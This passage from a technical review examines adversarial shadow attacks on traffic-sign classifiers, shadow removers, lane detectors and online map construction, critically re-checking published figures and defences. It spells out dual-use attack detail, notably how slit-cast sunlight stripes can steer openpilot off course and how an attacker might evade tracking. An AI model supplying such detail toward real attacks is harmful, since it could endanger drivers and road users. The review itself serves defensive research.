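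Before training, a vision-language model writes one-sentence descriptions of the training images. A separate text network turns the descriptions for each class of sign into a list of numbers, and does the same for the class names. These lists then stay fixed.

Training adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong answers. The first pulls the network's internal representation of an image towards the text description of the correct class and away from the other descriptions. The second uses the class names to set softer targets, so that mistaking a 50 speed-limit sign for a 30 sign counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "no entry". The text isn't needed after training, so the car runs an ordinary classifier at its usual speed.

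MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four general-purpose networks on shadowed images. The table shows the share they classified correctly.

| Network | GTSRB, ordinary training | GTSRB, LAMDA | LISA, ordinary training | LISA, LAMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 73.9% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 56.7% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 64.8% |
| Swin-T | 71.1% | 74.4% | 60.5% | 65.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 76.3% | 60.2% | 70.3% |

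The ordinary networks already look much more robust than GTSRB-CNN, with its 9.53%, but they faced a far weaker attack. MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed all the shadows against GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, then tested the other networks on the finished images. LAMDA's 74% on ResNet-18 therefore isn't comparable to the 78% for edge maps, where the search ran against the defended network itself.

The 2022 attack left open whether shadows computed on a substitute network also fool other networks. The columns for ordinary training show that many do, since modern networks misclassified 29% to 43% of images with such shadows.

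The meaning of the text seems to matter. When the team replaced the descriptions and names with irrelevant text, ResNet-18's accuracy on shadowed German signs was 6.4 points lower than with ordinary training, instead of 12.5 points higher. They tested this on only one network and one dataset.

LAMDA's accuracy on unaltered German signs needs an independent check. With ordinary training, the four networks ranged from 96.0% to 99.5%. With LAMDA, all four reached 99.99%, or about one error in the 12,630 images of GTSRB's standard test set. It would be surprising for four such different networks to reach the same near-perfect score. The team also tried eight weightings of the two penalties and recommended the one that did best, apparently on the same test images, which tends to inflate the measured accuracy.

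The study compared LAMDA with nine general defences, and some of the results show why shadows need their own defence. Median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours, works well against scattered noise. Chen and colleagues found that it raised a stop-sign detector's score from 70 to 95 out of 100 under random noise. But on shadowed German signs, it lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 points in all four networks. A shadow is one large patch with a clean edge, so the filter leaves it in place while blurring the digits.

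The comparison left out adversarial training because every method had to train only on unaltered images. It therefore doesn't show whether LAMDA does better than the easier method of adding random shadows to the training images.

### Attackers who know the defence

Of the defences here, only random-shadow training and the edge and threshold maps were tested by searching for shadows that fool the defended network, and in both cases the search still used the 2022 method. A determined attacker would change that method, for example by using shadows with more sides, which worked better than triangles on the undefended networks. The 78% for edge maps would probably fall against such an attack, but no published test appears to have tried one.

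A more specific attack could exploit the similarity between shadow edges and digit edges in an edge map. The attacker would favour shadows whose edges extend a painted stroke or close a gap, for instance to make a 3 resemble an 8. The search for shadows would only need an extra term in its score.

A first test of LAMDA would only need to run the existing swarm search on the defended network. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave the study of attackers with direct access for future work. Their physical test used printed patches on one speed-limit sign and included no shadows. In that test, LAMDA raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16.

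All the shadow results for these defences come from painted shadows with sharp edges. On a sign 60 centimetres wide, a board one metre away casts a soft edge narrower than one pixel of the classifier's image, so the painted version is realistic. A board ten metres away casts a soft edge about five pixels wide, which an edge detector may miss while still finding the digits. Edge maps could therefore work better against distant boards than the published figures suggest, and testing this with real cardboard would be cheap.

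## Shadow removal as a defence and as a target

The defences described so far leave the shadow in the picture and make the classifier more robust to it. A removal program would instead try to restore a fully lit sign before classification. This helps only if the program damages the picture less than the shadow did, which experiments can test by measuring recognition before and after removal. Most of these experiments use faces.

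### Faces with and without their shadows

*Improving Shadow Suppression for Illumination Robust Face Recognition* (2017) tested a shadow removal step that is based on Finlayson's edge method and rebuilds the face in full colour. The table shows how four recognition methods performed before and after this step. VGG-Face is a neural network, and the other three are older, hand-designed ways of describing a face.

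| Method | Identification, before | Identification, after | Verification, before | Verification, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBP | 44.0% | 48.3% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| LPQ | 58.0% | 62.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| LGBP | 75.5% | 77.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| VGG-Face | 99.7% | 100% | 92.5% | 93.6% |

In the identification test, the software had to match 1,224 photographs taken under varied lighting to the right person among 68. In the verification test, it had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, with a threshold that allowed one false match in a thousand. Shadow removal helped every method, but the neural network had little room to improve and correctly identified only about four more photographs.

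The three older methods are often combined with a separate lighting correction, and the paper tested twelve of these. Shadow removal lowered the score in 11 of the 80 comparisons, by up to 3.1 percentage points. The paper attributes these drops to removal smoothing the face along the former shadow edges, which some of the corrections then exaggerate.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Shadow Removal for Facial Landmark Detection and Beyond*, studied software that locates 68 points on a face, such as the corners of the mouth. They added shadows of different darkness, size, shape and position to 689 photographs to make 55,809 test images. They measured error as the average distance between the predicted and true points, as a percentage of the distance between the eyes.

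For SAN, one of three landmark detectors in the study, the shadows raised the error from 4.04 to 5.17. A shadow removal network called AEFNet reduced it to 4.50, reversing a little over half of the increase. AEFNet also cut the colour error inside the shadows from 33.27 to 9.14, but it altered unshadowed parts of the face that needed no repair, raising the colour error there from 0.53 to 2.39.

This side effect matters most when the shadow is small. Removing shadows that covered 80% to 90% of the picture lowered the landmark error by 22.5%. Removing shadows that covered 10% to 20% lowered it by only 0.6% and left the pictures 40% further from the unshadowed originals than they had been with the shadow. Another network, MaskShadow-GAN, raised the error of all three detectors on the painted shadows, including by 4.8% for the HRNet detector on medium-sized ones.

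Fu and colleagues then trained a version of AEFNet to improve SAN's landmark detection as well as restore the picture, which lowered the landmark error from 4.50 to 4.33. Most of that gain came from adding SAN's error to the training objective. A defender could similarly add a sign classifier's error when training a shadow remover.

Training data still limit shadow removal, even for faces. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Shadows* that existing methods struggle to preserve texture and lack real pairs of images with and without shadows to learn from. Their dataset has 1,081 pairs, made in Photoshop.

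### Road scenes

Shadows clearly affect software that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, car, sign and so on. *Shadow Transfer* (2019) gives an example in which the labels for one scene changed drastically within hours, especially where the shadows and brightness had changed. It's less clear that removing the shadows helps.

Maddern, Stewart and colleagues (2014), in *Illumination Invariant Imaging*, proposed an invariant image for self-driving vehicles that needs only one number from the camera's specifications. Alshammari, Akcay and Breckon, in *On the Impact of Illumination-Invariant Image Pre-transformation*, later compared it with three other invariant images. They retrained the same labelling network on each kind of image, using 367 street photographs for training and 233 for testing. They also tried adding hue and saturation to each invariant image to restore some of the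 lost colour.

| Input | All pixels correct | Sign pixels correct | All pixels, with hue and saturation | Sign pixels, with hue and saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | 81% | 43% | – | – |
| Krajník's invariant image | 80% | 42% | 87% | 55% |
| Maddern's | 78% | 38% | 87% | 44% |
| Finlayson's | 79% | 37% | 81% | 47% |
| Álvarez's | 69% | 35% | 71% | 38% |

Used alone, none of the four invariant images beat ordinary colour. Three did when combined with hue and saturation, two of them by more than six points. However, the comparison has no control in which the network receives hue and saturation with ordinary brightness, so some of the gain may come from the colour coding rather than the weaker shadows.

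Even the improved images would be a poor input for reading signs. Maddern's formula is

invariant value = 0.5 + log(green) − 0.48 log(blue) − 0.52 log(red)

The illumination-invariant image gives every shade of grey the same value, 0.5, so black digits vanish on a white sign, as they do in Finlayson's images. Adding hue and saturation to make the hybrid image doesn't bring the digits back, because black and white both have zero saturation and no hue. The hybrid image could therefore help software find a US speed-limit sign while erasing the number on it.

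A more recent method, SENA, keeps the brightness channel. Sabry, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) designed it to soften shadows by day and brighten scenes at night. *Shadow Erosion and Nighttime Adaptability for Camera-Based Automated Driving Applications* reports that SENA improved a network that marks the drivable road. That test compared SENA with another contrast-enhancement method, CLAHE, and used only night images, so it did not measure the effect of removing daylight shadows.

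### Removal under a deliberate attack

Fu and colleagues also tested removal against shadows designed to cause errors. Their attack starts with one of 132 silhouettes and follows the landmark detector's gradient for 40 steps, adjusting the silhouette's position, proportions and darkness. This white-box attack raised SAN's error from 4.05 to 10.22. Removing the shadows with AEFNet brought the error back down to about 4.2.

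AEFNet repaired the adversarial shadows more completely than the ordinary ones. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues trained it on 1,500 shadows from the same attack. Another is that the attack could also change each pixel of the silhouette by up to about 5%, adding a fine pattern that no real object would cast. A network that smooths the picture could easily remove this pattern.

The attacker in this test also didn't know about AEFNet, since the program computed each shadow against the landmark detector alone and applied removal afterwards. The result shows that removal can work against a familiar attack not designed to evade it, which is the easiest case for the defender.

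No published study appears to have used shadows to attack a system that runs a shadow detector or remover before a traffic-sign classifier. The case for removing shadows from signs therefore rests on results from faces and on what is known about how the networks work.

### What could go wrong on a sign

A shadow remover can damage a sign that has no shadow on it. SENA marks a pixel as shadow if it is darker than the image's average and below a fixed brightness, so it marks a black digit in full sun as shadow. Trained detectors use more evidence, but they also mistake dark surfaces for shadow.

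The light grey sign from the earlier example shows how a mask that covers sunlit pixels can do harm. In full light, the sign's background has a value of 198 and its digit 48, and the simulated shadow lowers these to 81 and 25. Le and Samaras's relighting formula restores both with *w* = 2.68 and *b* = −19. If the mask also includes a sunlit part of the digit, the formula raises that part from 48 to 110. This fades part of the digit the classifier needs to read, reducing its contrast with the background from 150 levels to 88.

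Errors at the shadow's edge have a similar effect. If the mask is one pixel too small, a dark line with a pixel value of 81 remains on a background of 198. If it is one pixel too large, the formula turns the extra strip pure white, which differs less from the background, by 57 levels. In the 32-by-32 images that the sign classifiers receive, one pixel covers about 2 cm of a 60 cm sign, so a one-pixel line is wide enough to resemble part of a stroke. Guo and colleagues found that such traces are common with hard-edged shadows, because networks often confuse the shadow's edge with the edges of objects.

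The attacker can also choose a shadow that the network handles badly. The ISTD+ training photographs contain mostly hard shadows, but a board far from the sign casts a soft one. Guo and colleagues took networks trained on ISTD+ and tested them on a collection of soft shadows. BMNet scored 14.19 dB, which was worse than the 16.43 dB for the unprocessed photographs. ShadowFormer scored 27.01 dB, so the defence depends heavily on which network is used.

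Image size also makes shadow removal harder. Researchers usually test removers on 256-by-256-pixel images of whole scenes. A tightly cropped sign provides much less context, and a painted shadow that stops exactly at the sign's border is unlike anything in the training set. Running the remover on the whole camera image would restore the context, but shrinking a frame from 1,280 to 256 pixels wide would reduce a 32-pixel-wide sign to about six pixels.

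### Searching through the remover

The 2022 attack would need almost no changes to target a classifier that runs after a shadow remover, because its swarm search uses only the final confidence score. The search would then tend to find shadows that the detector misses, or that leave edges resembling a digit after removal.

An attacker could try to evade the detector with faint shadows, the kind Le and colleagues used to train A+D Net. The original attack still succeeded on 73% of the US signs at *k* = 0.70, so if the detector misses such a shadow, the classifier faces the same attack as it would without the defence.

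Shadow removal would hardly slow the attacker. Guo and colleagues measured about 0.03 seconds per image for ShadowFormer on a workstation graphics card. At *k* = 0.43, the average successful attack on LISA-CNN took 91 queries, so removal would add about three seconds. The defender has to run removal on every frame, and at 30 frames per second, 0.03 seconds is nearly all the time available. ShadowDiffusion, which is often more accurate, takes 0.72 seconds per image.

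An attacker who has the weights could also follow the gradient through both networks. A removal network can bring its own vulnerabilities into a defence, as Wang and colleagues warned about neural edge detectors in their work on edge maps.

A useful first test would be to run the swarm search against the combined system and also count how many unshadowed signs the remover spoils. Without that count, a remover that blurs every sign could look like a success. Existing code covers most of this test.

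### Adding noise to attack the remover

Researchers have attacked removal networks directly, but with digital noise instead of shadows. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-Adaptive Attacks*, looked for small changes to an image file that make the remover's output as different as possible from its normal output:

choose the noise that maximises the distance between remover(image) and remover(image + noise)

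A standard attack allows every pixel to change by the same amount. In a photograph with a shadow, this makes the noise easy to see in the dark region, because people notice a change more readily when it is large relative to the original brightness. The shadow-adaptive attack therefore makes the limit proportional to the pixel's own value:

|change in a pixel| ≤ ε × pixel value

With ε = 16/255, each pixel can change by about 6% of its value, so a lit pixel of 200 can change by 12.5 levels and a shadowed pixel of 40 by only 2.5. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues set the uniform attack's limit to ε times the picture's average brightness, which gives both attacks the same total allowance. If that average is 128, the uniform attack can change every pixel by 8 levels, which is 4% of the lit pixel's value but 20% of the shadowed pixel's.

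The program starts with random noise and improves it over 20 rounds. In each round, it calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the output, moves every pixel a fixed step in the more harmful direction, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. The calculation requires the shadow remover's weights.

The table gives the results for ShadowFormer in decibels, where lower values mean a more successful attack.

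| Dataset | ε | No attack | Uniform noise | Shadow-adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISTD | 8/255 | 30.58 | 19.40 | 19.68 |
| ISTD | 16/255 | 30.58 | 16.44 | 16.62 |
| ISTD+ | 8/255 | 32.73 | 26.44 | 27.28 |
| ISTD+ | 16/255 | 32.73 | 22.74 | 23.65 |

The adaptive noise did slightly less damage by this measure in all four cases. Its advantage is that it is harder to see. Wang and colleagues support this with example images and the relative size of the changes rather than a test on viewers. On ISTD, the stronger attack increased the typical error from about 8 levels to 38.

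They also ran the adaptive attack on four other networks: BMNet, Unfold-Shadow, SG-ShadowNet and DC-ShadowNet. They report that all five lost around 10 dB on ISTD at the highest setting, although their own figures for ShadowFormer show a loss of 14 dB. The paper shows the individual losses of the other four only as curves and doesn't rank the designs, so it gives no firm basis for calling any of them the most robust.

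The four networks trained on matched pairs held up better inside the shadow than outside it on ISTD, but better outside it on ISTD+. This is possibly because the mismatched colours in ISTD teach a network to alter lit areas too, which makes those areas more vulnerable to the noise. DC-ShadowNet, which learns without matched pairs, held up better inside the shadow on both datasets.

The attacker has to add this noise to the image file between the camera and the remover, not cast it as a shadow in the scene, and someone with that access could attack the sign classifier directly. Wang and colleagues also measured only picture quality and did not run a classifier on the remover's output, so a loss of 14 dB can't be converted into a number of misread signs. The benchmark does show that removal networks are as vulnerable to computed noise as other neural networks, and a defender who adds one gives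 the attacker a second network to target.

There appears to be no later benchmark of attacks on shadow-removal networks, or any comparable benchmark for shadow detectors. The closest example of an attack on shadow removal in a real scene targets lane-detection software and reportedly exploits how that software handles shadows.

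## False lane markings made of sunlight

The negative shadow attack draws bright stripes on a road so that lane-detection software mistakes them for painted lines. The attacker cuts two long slits in a canopy or fence beside the road, and sunlight passes through them onto the shaded asphalt. Each stripe is a negative shadow, a bright patch surrounded by shadow. *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack. The team's heavily revised 2026 version, *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, adds a drive with a real car and new defences, and some of its figures differ from those of 2024.

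The attack targets automated lane centring, a driver-assistance function that steers the car along the middle of its lane while the driver supervises. A stripe of sunlight on a shaded road can look fairly similar to the painted lines that the function relies on. In the lighting of the earlier examples, asphalt has a value of 10 in full sun and 2 in shadow, so the sunlit stripe is five times as bright as the shaded road beside it. A white line that reflects 90% of the light is nine times as bright as the asphalt around it.

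Earlier attacks on lane centring needed black paint or a printed patch on the road surface. In this attack, the attacker stays on private property. The paper describes this as a legal grey zone, although deliberately causing a crash is an offence whatever the means.

### How long a stripe can be

The attack needs long stripes, since short ones rarely pass for lane markings. The 2026 paper calculates the length of the shadow from a canopy on the front of a building as

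shadow length = *h* / tan(sun's altitude) + canopy length × cos(sun's azimuth − θ)

where *h* is the height of the canopy, the altitude is the sun's angle above the horizon, the azimuth is its compass direction, and θ is the direction of the canopy. Take a 5 m canopy at a height of 10 m, in line with the sun so that the cosine is 1. With the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow is 10 + 5 = 15 m long. With the sun at 10 degrees, it is 57 + 5 = 62 m long.

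However, this distance runs from the wall to the far end of the shadow, and most of it is the building's shadow. The sun's rays are nearly parallel, so a horizontal canopy casts a shadow of its own length on level ground, and a slit in it can't produce a stripe much longer than the slit. The 5 m canopy therefore produces a 5 m stripe whether the sun is high or low, and a 25 m stripe would need a canopy about 25 m long.

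A low sun stretches the image of a slit in an upright panel. With the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a vertical slit 5 m tall produces a stripe 28 m long. But the stripe points directly away from the sun, so it only resembles a lane marking on a road that runs the same way. The paper recommends north-south roads and properties that face east or west, where a low morning or evening sun would cast the stripe across the road.

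A low sun also blurs the stripe. When the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, light travels 58 m from the canopy to the ground, and the stripe's soft edge is more than half a metre wide. A 12 cm slit, the width of a typical road line, then produces a faint band much wider than a real marking, and even the middle of the band receives only about a quarter of the direct sunlight. At 45 degrees, the light travels 14 m and the soft edge is about 13 cm wide, so a recognisable stripe is possible. It would drift by roughly 6 cm per minute as the sun moves, unless the attacker uses a motorised mount.

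To estimate how often the attack is possible, the 2026 paper examined five years of sunlight data from five US locations. It counted a time as suitable if the formula gave a shadow length of at least 25 m and the direct sunlight was strong enough. A median of 9% to 17% of daylight was suitable with a canopy 10 m up, and 2% to 4% with one 5 m up. The formula's shadow length includes the building's shadow, so these figures don't show how often a short canopy could produce a 25 m stripe.

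### Finding a stripe that looks like paint

The program describes each stripe by its width (*W*), its length (*L*), its sideways distance from the real line (*D*) and its angle to that line (β). It searches widths from 0.1 to 3.6 m, lengths from 1 to 40 m and distances from 0.1 to 3.5 m, keeping the stripe inside one lane. It draws each candidate on a bird's-eye view of the road by raising the lightness inside the stripe by 20 levels out of 255. It converts the picture to the driver's view and runs three neural lane detectors (CLRerNet, HybridNets and TwinLiteNet) on it.

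The score for each stripe, called its fitness, is

fitness = 0.5 × average overlap + 0.5 × share of detectors misled

The overlap is the share of the stripe's pixels that a detector labels as lane marking. A detector counts as misled if the overlap exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the three overlaps are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.4 and two of the three detectors are misled, so the fitness is 0.53. Overlaps of 1.0, 0.2 and 0 have the same average but mislead only one detector, so the fitness is 0.37. Fitness is therefore higher for stripes that work on several detectors, which matters to an attacker who doesn't know what software a passing car uses.

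As in the attack on sign sequences, a genetic algorithm improves the candidates each round. It needs only the detectors' outputs. All three detectors consistently accepted stripes that were about 6 to 36 cm wide, longer than 10 m and within 15 degrees of the real line. HybridNets was harder to mislead than the others and mostly accepted stripes close to the centre line or the kerb.

The 2024 version recommended stripes about 1.2 m wide, based on the average width of the successful ones. An average over a wide range is a poor guide to the best width, and the recommendation is contradicted by the same paper's tests with a simulated canopy, in which no detector accepted a stripe more than three times as wide as a real line.

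Most stripes don't mislead the lane detectors. In another test in the 2026 paper, 2,000 stripes with a stronger brightness difference misled TwinLiteNet 403 times (20%), CLRerNet 263 times (13%) and HybridNets 211 times (11%). An attacker who places the slits carelessly would probably fail, and most accidental gaps in a fence probably wouldn't mislead the detectors either.

### Why the attack needs two stripes

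A false line in the detector's output does not necessarily change the car's path. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested this by connecting openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, to the driving simulator CARLA. They used three situations: a left turn that the car should take, a two-way street with an oncoming car, and a straight road with a bus stop on the right.

With one stripe, openpilot treated the false line as a lane marking but still drove safely. In the left-turn test, it took the space between the stripe and the kerb to be the lane. When the kerb curved left, this space widened and the car followed the kerb round the corner. In the other two tests, the car returned to the real lane after passing the stripe.

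A second stripe, parallel to the first, completes a false lane, so openpilot no longer needs the kerb or the real markings to locate the road. The car drove straight on at the turn, crossed into the path of the oncoming car, or hit the bus stop.

The 2024 version tested each situation at five speeds from 10 to 60 mph. The table covers some of the stripe lengths and shows the number of speeds at which the attack succeeded for each.

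| Stripe length | Left turn | Oncoming car | Bus stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |
| 20 m | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 15 |
| 40 m | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 9 of 15 |
| 50 m | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 11 of 15 |
| 70 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 15 |

The revised paper reports an average success rate of 93.33% (14 out of 15) for stripes 35 m long. The 2024 version reports the same rate at 70 m, but only 9 out of 15 at 40 m. Successes at individual speeds follow the same pattern in the revised results for 25 m and 35 m as in the original results for 50 m and 70 m, so these look like the same results with the lengths halved. The change matters because a 70 m canopy would be far harder to build than a 35 m one, but the reason for it is unclear.

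A driver would have little time to correct the steering. In the examples from the 2024 version, the car reached the hazard between 0.4 and 2.2 seconds after it began to deviate. The paper cites 2.5 seconds as a typical reaction time for people supervising such a system.

### A model road and a real car

The first physical test used a model road 165 cm long and 45 cm wide. A lamp shining through two slits cast stripes of light on the model. The team moved a Comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot in real cars, along the road by hand with a magnet. The device identified the right-hand stripe as a lane line, then the left-hand one, and its planned path shifted into the space between them. The test reproduced the perception error, but the device wasn't steering anything.

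The lamp also magnified the slits in a way the sun would not. Slits 42 cm long and 0.31 cm wide produced stripes 64 cm long and 2.2 cm wide. Brighter stripes caused the error after a shorter distance. The device moved 63.5 cm before the error at 40 lux, but only about 10 cm at 757 lux.

The 2026 version adds a staged drive on private ground, in which a car with a Comma 3X left its lane and hit a barrier. This is the strongest evidence that the stripes can affect actual steering. But the paper describes the lane dimensions as standard when the lane was only 1.6 m wide, less than half the 3.6 m it gives for a typical US lane. That is narrower than most cars, which leaves no room for even a small steering error. One drive also can't establish a success rate or show what would happen at normal speed on a full-width road.

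### What viewers noticed

A supervising driver who sees something odd can take over, so the attack also depends on the stripes looking ordinary. To test this, the team showed 60 people recorded drives from the simulator and told them the study was about different weather conditions. The viewers pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal.

| Recording | Share with no alert |
|---|---|
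| Clear day, with stripes | 80% |
| Wet road, with stripes | 85% |
| Clear day, without stripes | 86% |

On a clear day, viewers pressed the alert key in 20% of viewings with stripes and 14% without them, a difference of about four people out of 60. This supports the claim that the stripes are inconspicuous, but most viewers rarely pressed the key at all. A test with an obvious hazard would have shown whether they were paying enough attention to react to one.

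According to the abstract, 83.6% of participants failed to detect the stripes, but the average for the two attack recordings is 82.5%. Including the 86% from the recording without stripes raises the average to 83.67%, so the published figure probably includes viewers who correctly saw nothing wrong. The 2024 version applied its "missed detection rate" to both kinds of recording. The 2026 version separates the two measures but still has 83.6% in its abstract.

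The conditions also differed from real driving. The roads had no traffic, and the car moved at only 8 to 10 km/h during the attack recordings. Viewers therefore had plenty of time to look, but they had no car to control and no risk of injury. The wet-road recording was made under a bright, overcast sky, when a real canopy would cast weak stripes or none, so an attacker could hardly create the scene that produced the 85% figure.

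### Does shadow removal cause the error?

Both versions attribute the attack's success to shadow removal. In this explanation, lane-detection software first tries to remove shadows from the image. Because of intensity bias, it treats bright patches inside a shadow as lit ground and leaves them unchanged. The lane detector then mistakes them for paint.

Sunlight reaches the asphalt through the slit, so software that marks the stripe as sunlit is correct rather than biased. A perfect remover would brighten the surrounding asphalt from 2 to 10, the stripe's value, and the false line would disappear. A remover that missed the shadow would leave the stripe visible, as would a system with no remover.

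It is also doubtful that the tested systems remove shadows at all. The 2024 version, citing the papers behind CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet, says that advanced detectors use colour conversion and histogram equalisation, which spreads brightness values more evenly. Neither technique is the same as removing shadows. Neural detectors usually need only resized and rescaled input. Inspecting the code of the three detectors and openpilot would show whether any of them does more. The paper doesn't establish that any does, and none of its experiments switches off such extra processing.

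The computer search can't support the explanation either, because it brightens the inside of the stripe but does not darken the road around it. The detectors therefore accepted pale stripes on an ordinary picture of a road, with no canopy shadow for software to remove.

The 2026 version includes an experiment showing that the detectors respond to the brightness of the stripe itself. For every successful stripe among the 2,000, the team reduced the contrast inside the stripe without changing its shape or position. The false line disappeared in 99.3% of cases for TwinLiteNet, 99.1% for HybridNets and 84.4% for CLRerNet. The same adjustment to another part of the road removed the line in only 18.1%, 4.3% and 1.5% of cases, respectively.

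But a detector that only looks for long, bright, narrow shapes would respond the same way. According to the paper, the experiment doesn't isolate a particular shadow-removal method. Resemblance to paint explains all the published results equally well and needs fewer assumptions. A direct test would run the same scenes with and without a shadow remover. If resemblance is the cause, good shadow removal should weaken the attack.

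### Filters and tracking

The 2026 paper tested defences on images in which the stripe had already misled a detector. A defence counted as successful if the false line disappeared.

| Defence | False lines stopped |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise or median blur | Almost none |
| Fewer brightness levels (4 to 5 bits per colour) | About 10% to 18% |
| JPEG compression at quality 30 or higher | Usually less than 25% |
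| JPEG compression at quality 1 | About 39% to 45% |
| Tracking lines over time | 58.5% to 68.0% |

The first four process a single image and work mainly against fine patterns, so they don't remove a stripe many metres long, just as they don't remove a large triangular shadow on a sign. JPEG compression at quality 1 breaks the picture into coarse blocks, which would probably make real lane markings hard to detect too.

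Tracking uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each line's position from earlier frames and compares it with the new detection. A real lane line moves smoothly through the image as the car drives, so the filter can reject a line that suddenly appears somewhere else. Tracking was the best of the tested defences, but roughly a third or more of the false lines still got through. An attacker who knew about the filter could start the stripe almost on top of the real line and let it diverge slowly. The study didn't test stripes designed to evade tracking.

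The 2024 version of the paper proposed a different defence, a brightness filter that removes unusually bright spots before lane detection, and reported much better results. It reported that the filter defended CLRerNet in 74% of cases, TwinLiteNet in 87% and HybridNets in 100%. The 87% average matches the reduction claimed in the abstract of an earlier version. The 2026 version no longer lists this filter among its defences and describes the protection from image processing as limited.

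The 87% figure is not enough by itself to recommend the filter, because a filter that deleted every bright line would stop the attack completely but leave the car without a lane to follow. Real lane markings are also bright and narrow, and the 2024 version says only that the filter uses "contextual cues" to tell them from sunlight. It does not report how many real markings the filter erased.

### Computer-generated shadows and wet roads

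According to the negative shadow paper, cars with more automation should be safer because they can compare the camera image with a detailed stored map. But some systems build the map while driving, from the same kind of camera images that lane detectors use. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a program that searches for changes in a road's appearance that corrupt such maps.

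The attack targets MapTR, a neural network that turns images from six cameras around the car into an overhead map. The map shows lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings as lines. The car may plan a path off the road if a boundary is missing, or brake for no reason if a false one appears.

MIRAGE uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures, in this case from real driving scenes. The program converts the six photographs into the generator's internal code, changes the code slightly, and adds some noise. The generator then removes the noise during the last 6 of its 20 steps. The generator also receives the correct road layout, which keeps the lanes in place while the surface changes.

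MapTR then processes the new pictures, and the program follows the gradient to a more harmful code. This repeats 30 times. The program removes boundaries by lowering MapTR's confidence in the lines MapTR finds, and adds one by raising the confidence of candidate lines near a chosen spot, for example 6 m in front of the car. This requires full access to MapTR.

An optional term uses CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, to steer the changes towards "a road with shadows" or "a wet road surface". The term also penalises distorted cars, buildings and skies.

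Wang and colleagues compared MIRAGE with ordinary computed noise and with AdvPatch, an attack that places printed patterns beside the road. They tested each attack on 100 scenes per goal from the public nuScenes driving dataset.

| Attack | Boundaries found when removing them (8.14 before) | Boundaries found when adding them (8.97 before) | Images judged realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 2.28 | 7.15 | 28% to 52% |
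| AdvPatch | 6.58 | 8.91 | 0% to 8.5% |
| MIRAGE | 3.44 | 10.89 | 80% to 84% |

MIRAGE hid 57.7% of the boundaries, compared with 72.0% for pixel noise, but it was the only attack that added boundaries on average. When it hid boundaries, a simple route planner left the road in 52% of scenes.

According to the abstract, MIRAGE also corrupted 96% of planned trajectories. That measure counts any trajectory whose cost rises at all, so it hardly separates strong attacks from weak ones. When the goal was to add boundaries, AdvPatch barely changed their number but still corrupted 87% of trajectories by this measure.

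### How much depends on shadows

The results depend less on shadows than the examples suggest. MIRAGE hid 57.7% of boundaries both with the shadow phrase and with no phrase, and 53.8% with the wet-road phrase. When adding boundaries, it produced 1.88 per scene with no phrase, 2.10 with the shadow phrase and 2.15 with the wet-road phrase. The headline figure of 1.88 therefore comes from a search that wasn't steered towards shadows or wet roads.

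Steering with a phrase also doesn't guarantee a physically possible shadow. CLIP can score how much a picture looks like a shadowed road, but it doesn't calculate where the sun is or what object could cast the shadow. The program doesn't require a shadow to line up between adjacent cameras' pictures. An attacker who wanted to build the scene would first have to work out whether any arrangement of boards could produce it.

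The realism scores come from two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, not from people. Both models ranked the attacks in the same order and accepted 97% to 99% of the original photographs as realistic. But their agreement on individual images was low, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

Real driving scenes can cause similar failures without an attacker. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of 6,008 unaltered nuScenes samples, though most of these errors were minor. In two groups of 50 samples chosen for their severe errors, the planner left the road 24% and 28% of the time. Wang and colleagues also recorded their own drives and found missing and false boundaries in difficult conditions such as strong shadows. These findings make it plausible that an arranged shadow could cause errors too, but they don't confirm any particular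 scene from MIRAGE.

### Defences against MIRAGE and a test in chalk

Image filters helped less against MIRAGE than against pixel noise. Median filtering restored 80.7% of the boundaries that noise had hidden, but only 35.7% of those that MIRAGE had hidden. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, restored 32.6% of the boundaries that MIRAGE had hidden, but it removed over three quarters of the false boundaries.

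For future defences, Wang and colleagues suggest checking whether shadows fit the sun's position and the time of day, and comparing camera results with laser or radar measurements. Either could also help against negative shadows. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so its measurements of a sunlit stripe should match those of the surrounding asphalt.

The team's only physical test used chalk patterns on a closed road, not shadows or wet roads. The patterns came from a search the team had guided with the phrase "patterns on the ground", and two people copied the rough outlines onto the asphalt. The team then drove a Tesla with a 360-degree camera on its roof along the road and ran MapTR on the recordings. They did not test the Tesla's own software.

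The central lane divider disappeared from the map with one chalk pattern, and a false pedestrian crossing and a fragment of a false boundary appeared with the other. These errors were smaller than those in the digital versions but were of the intended kind. The test compared the chalked road only with the clean road, so it doesn't show whether arbitrary chalk marks would have caused similar errors. Chalk also changes the road's reflectance and stays in place when the sun moves, so the test provides no direct evidence that a shadow of the same shape would work.

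## Shadows in laser scans

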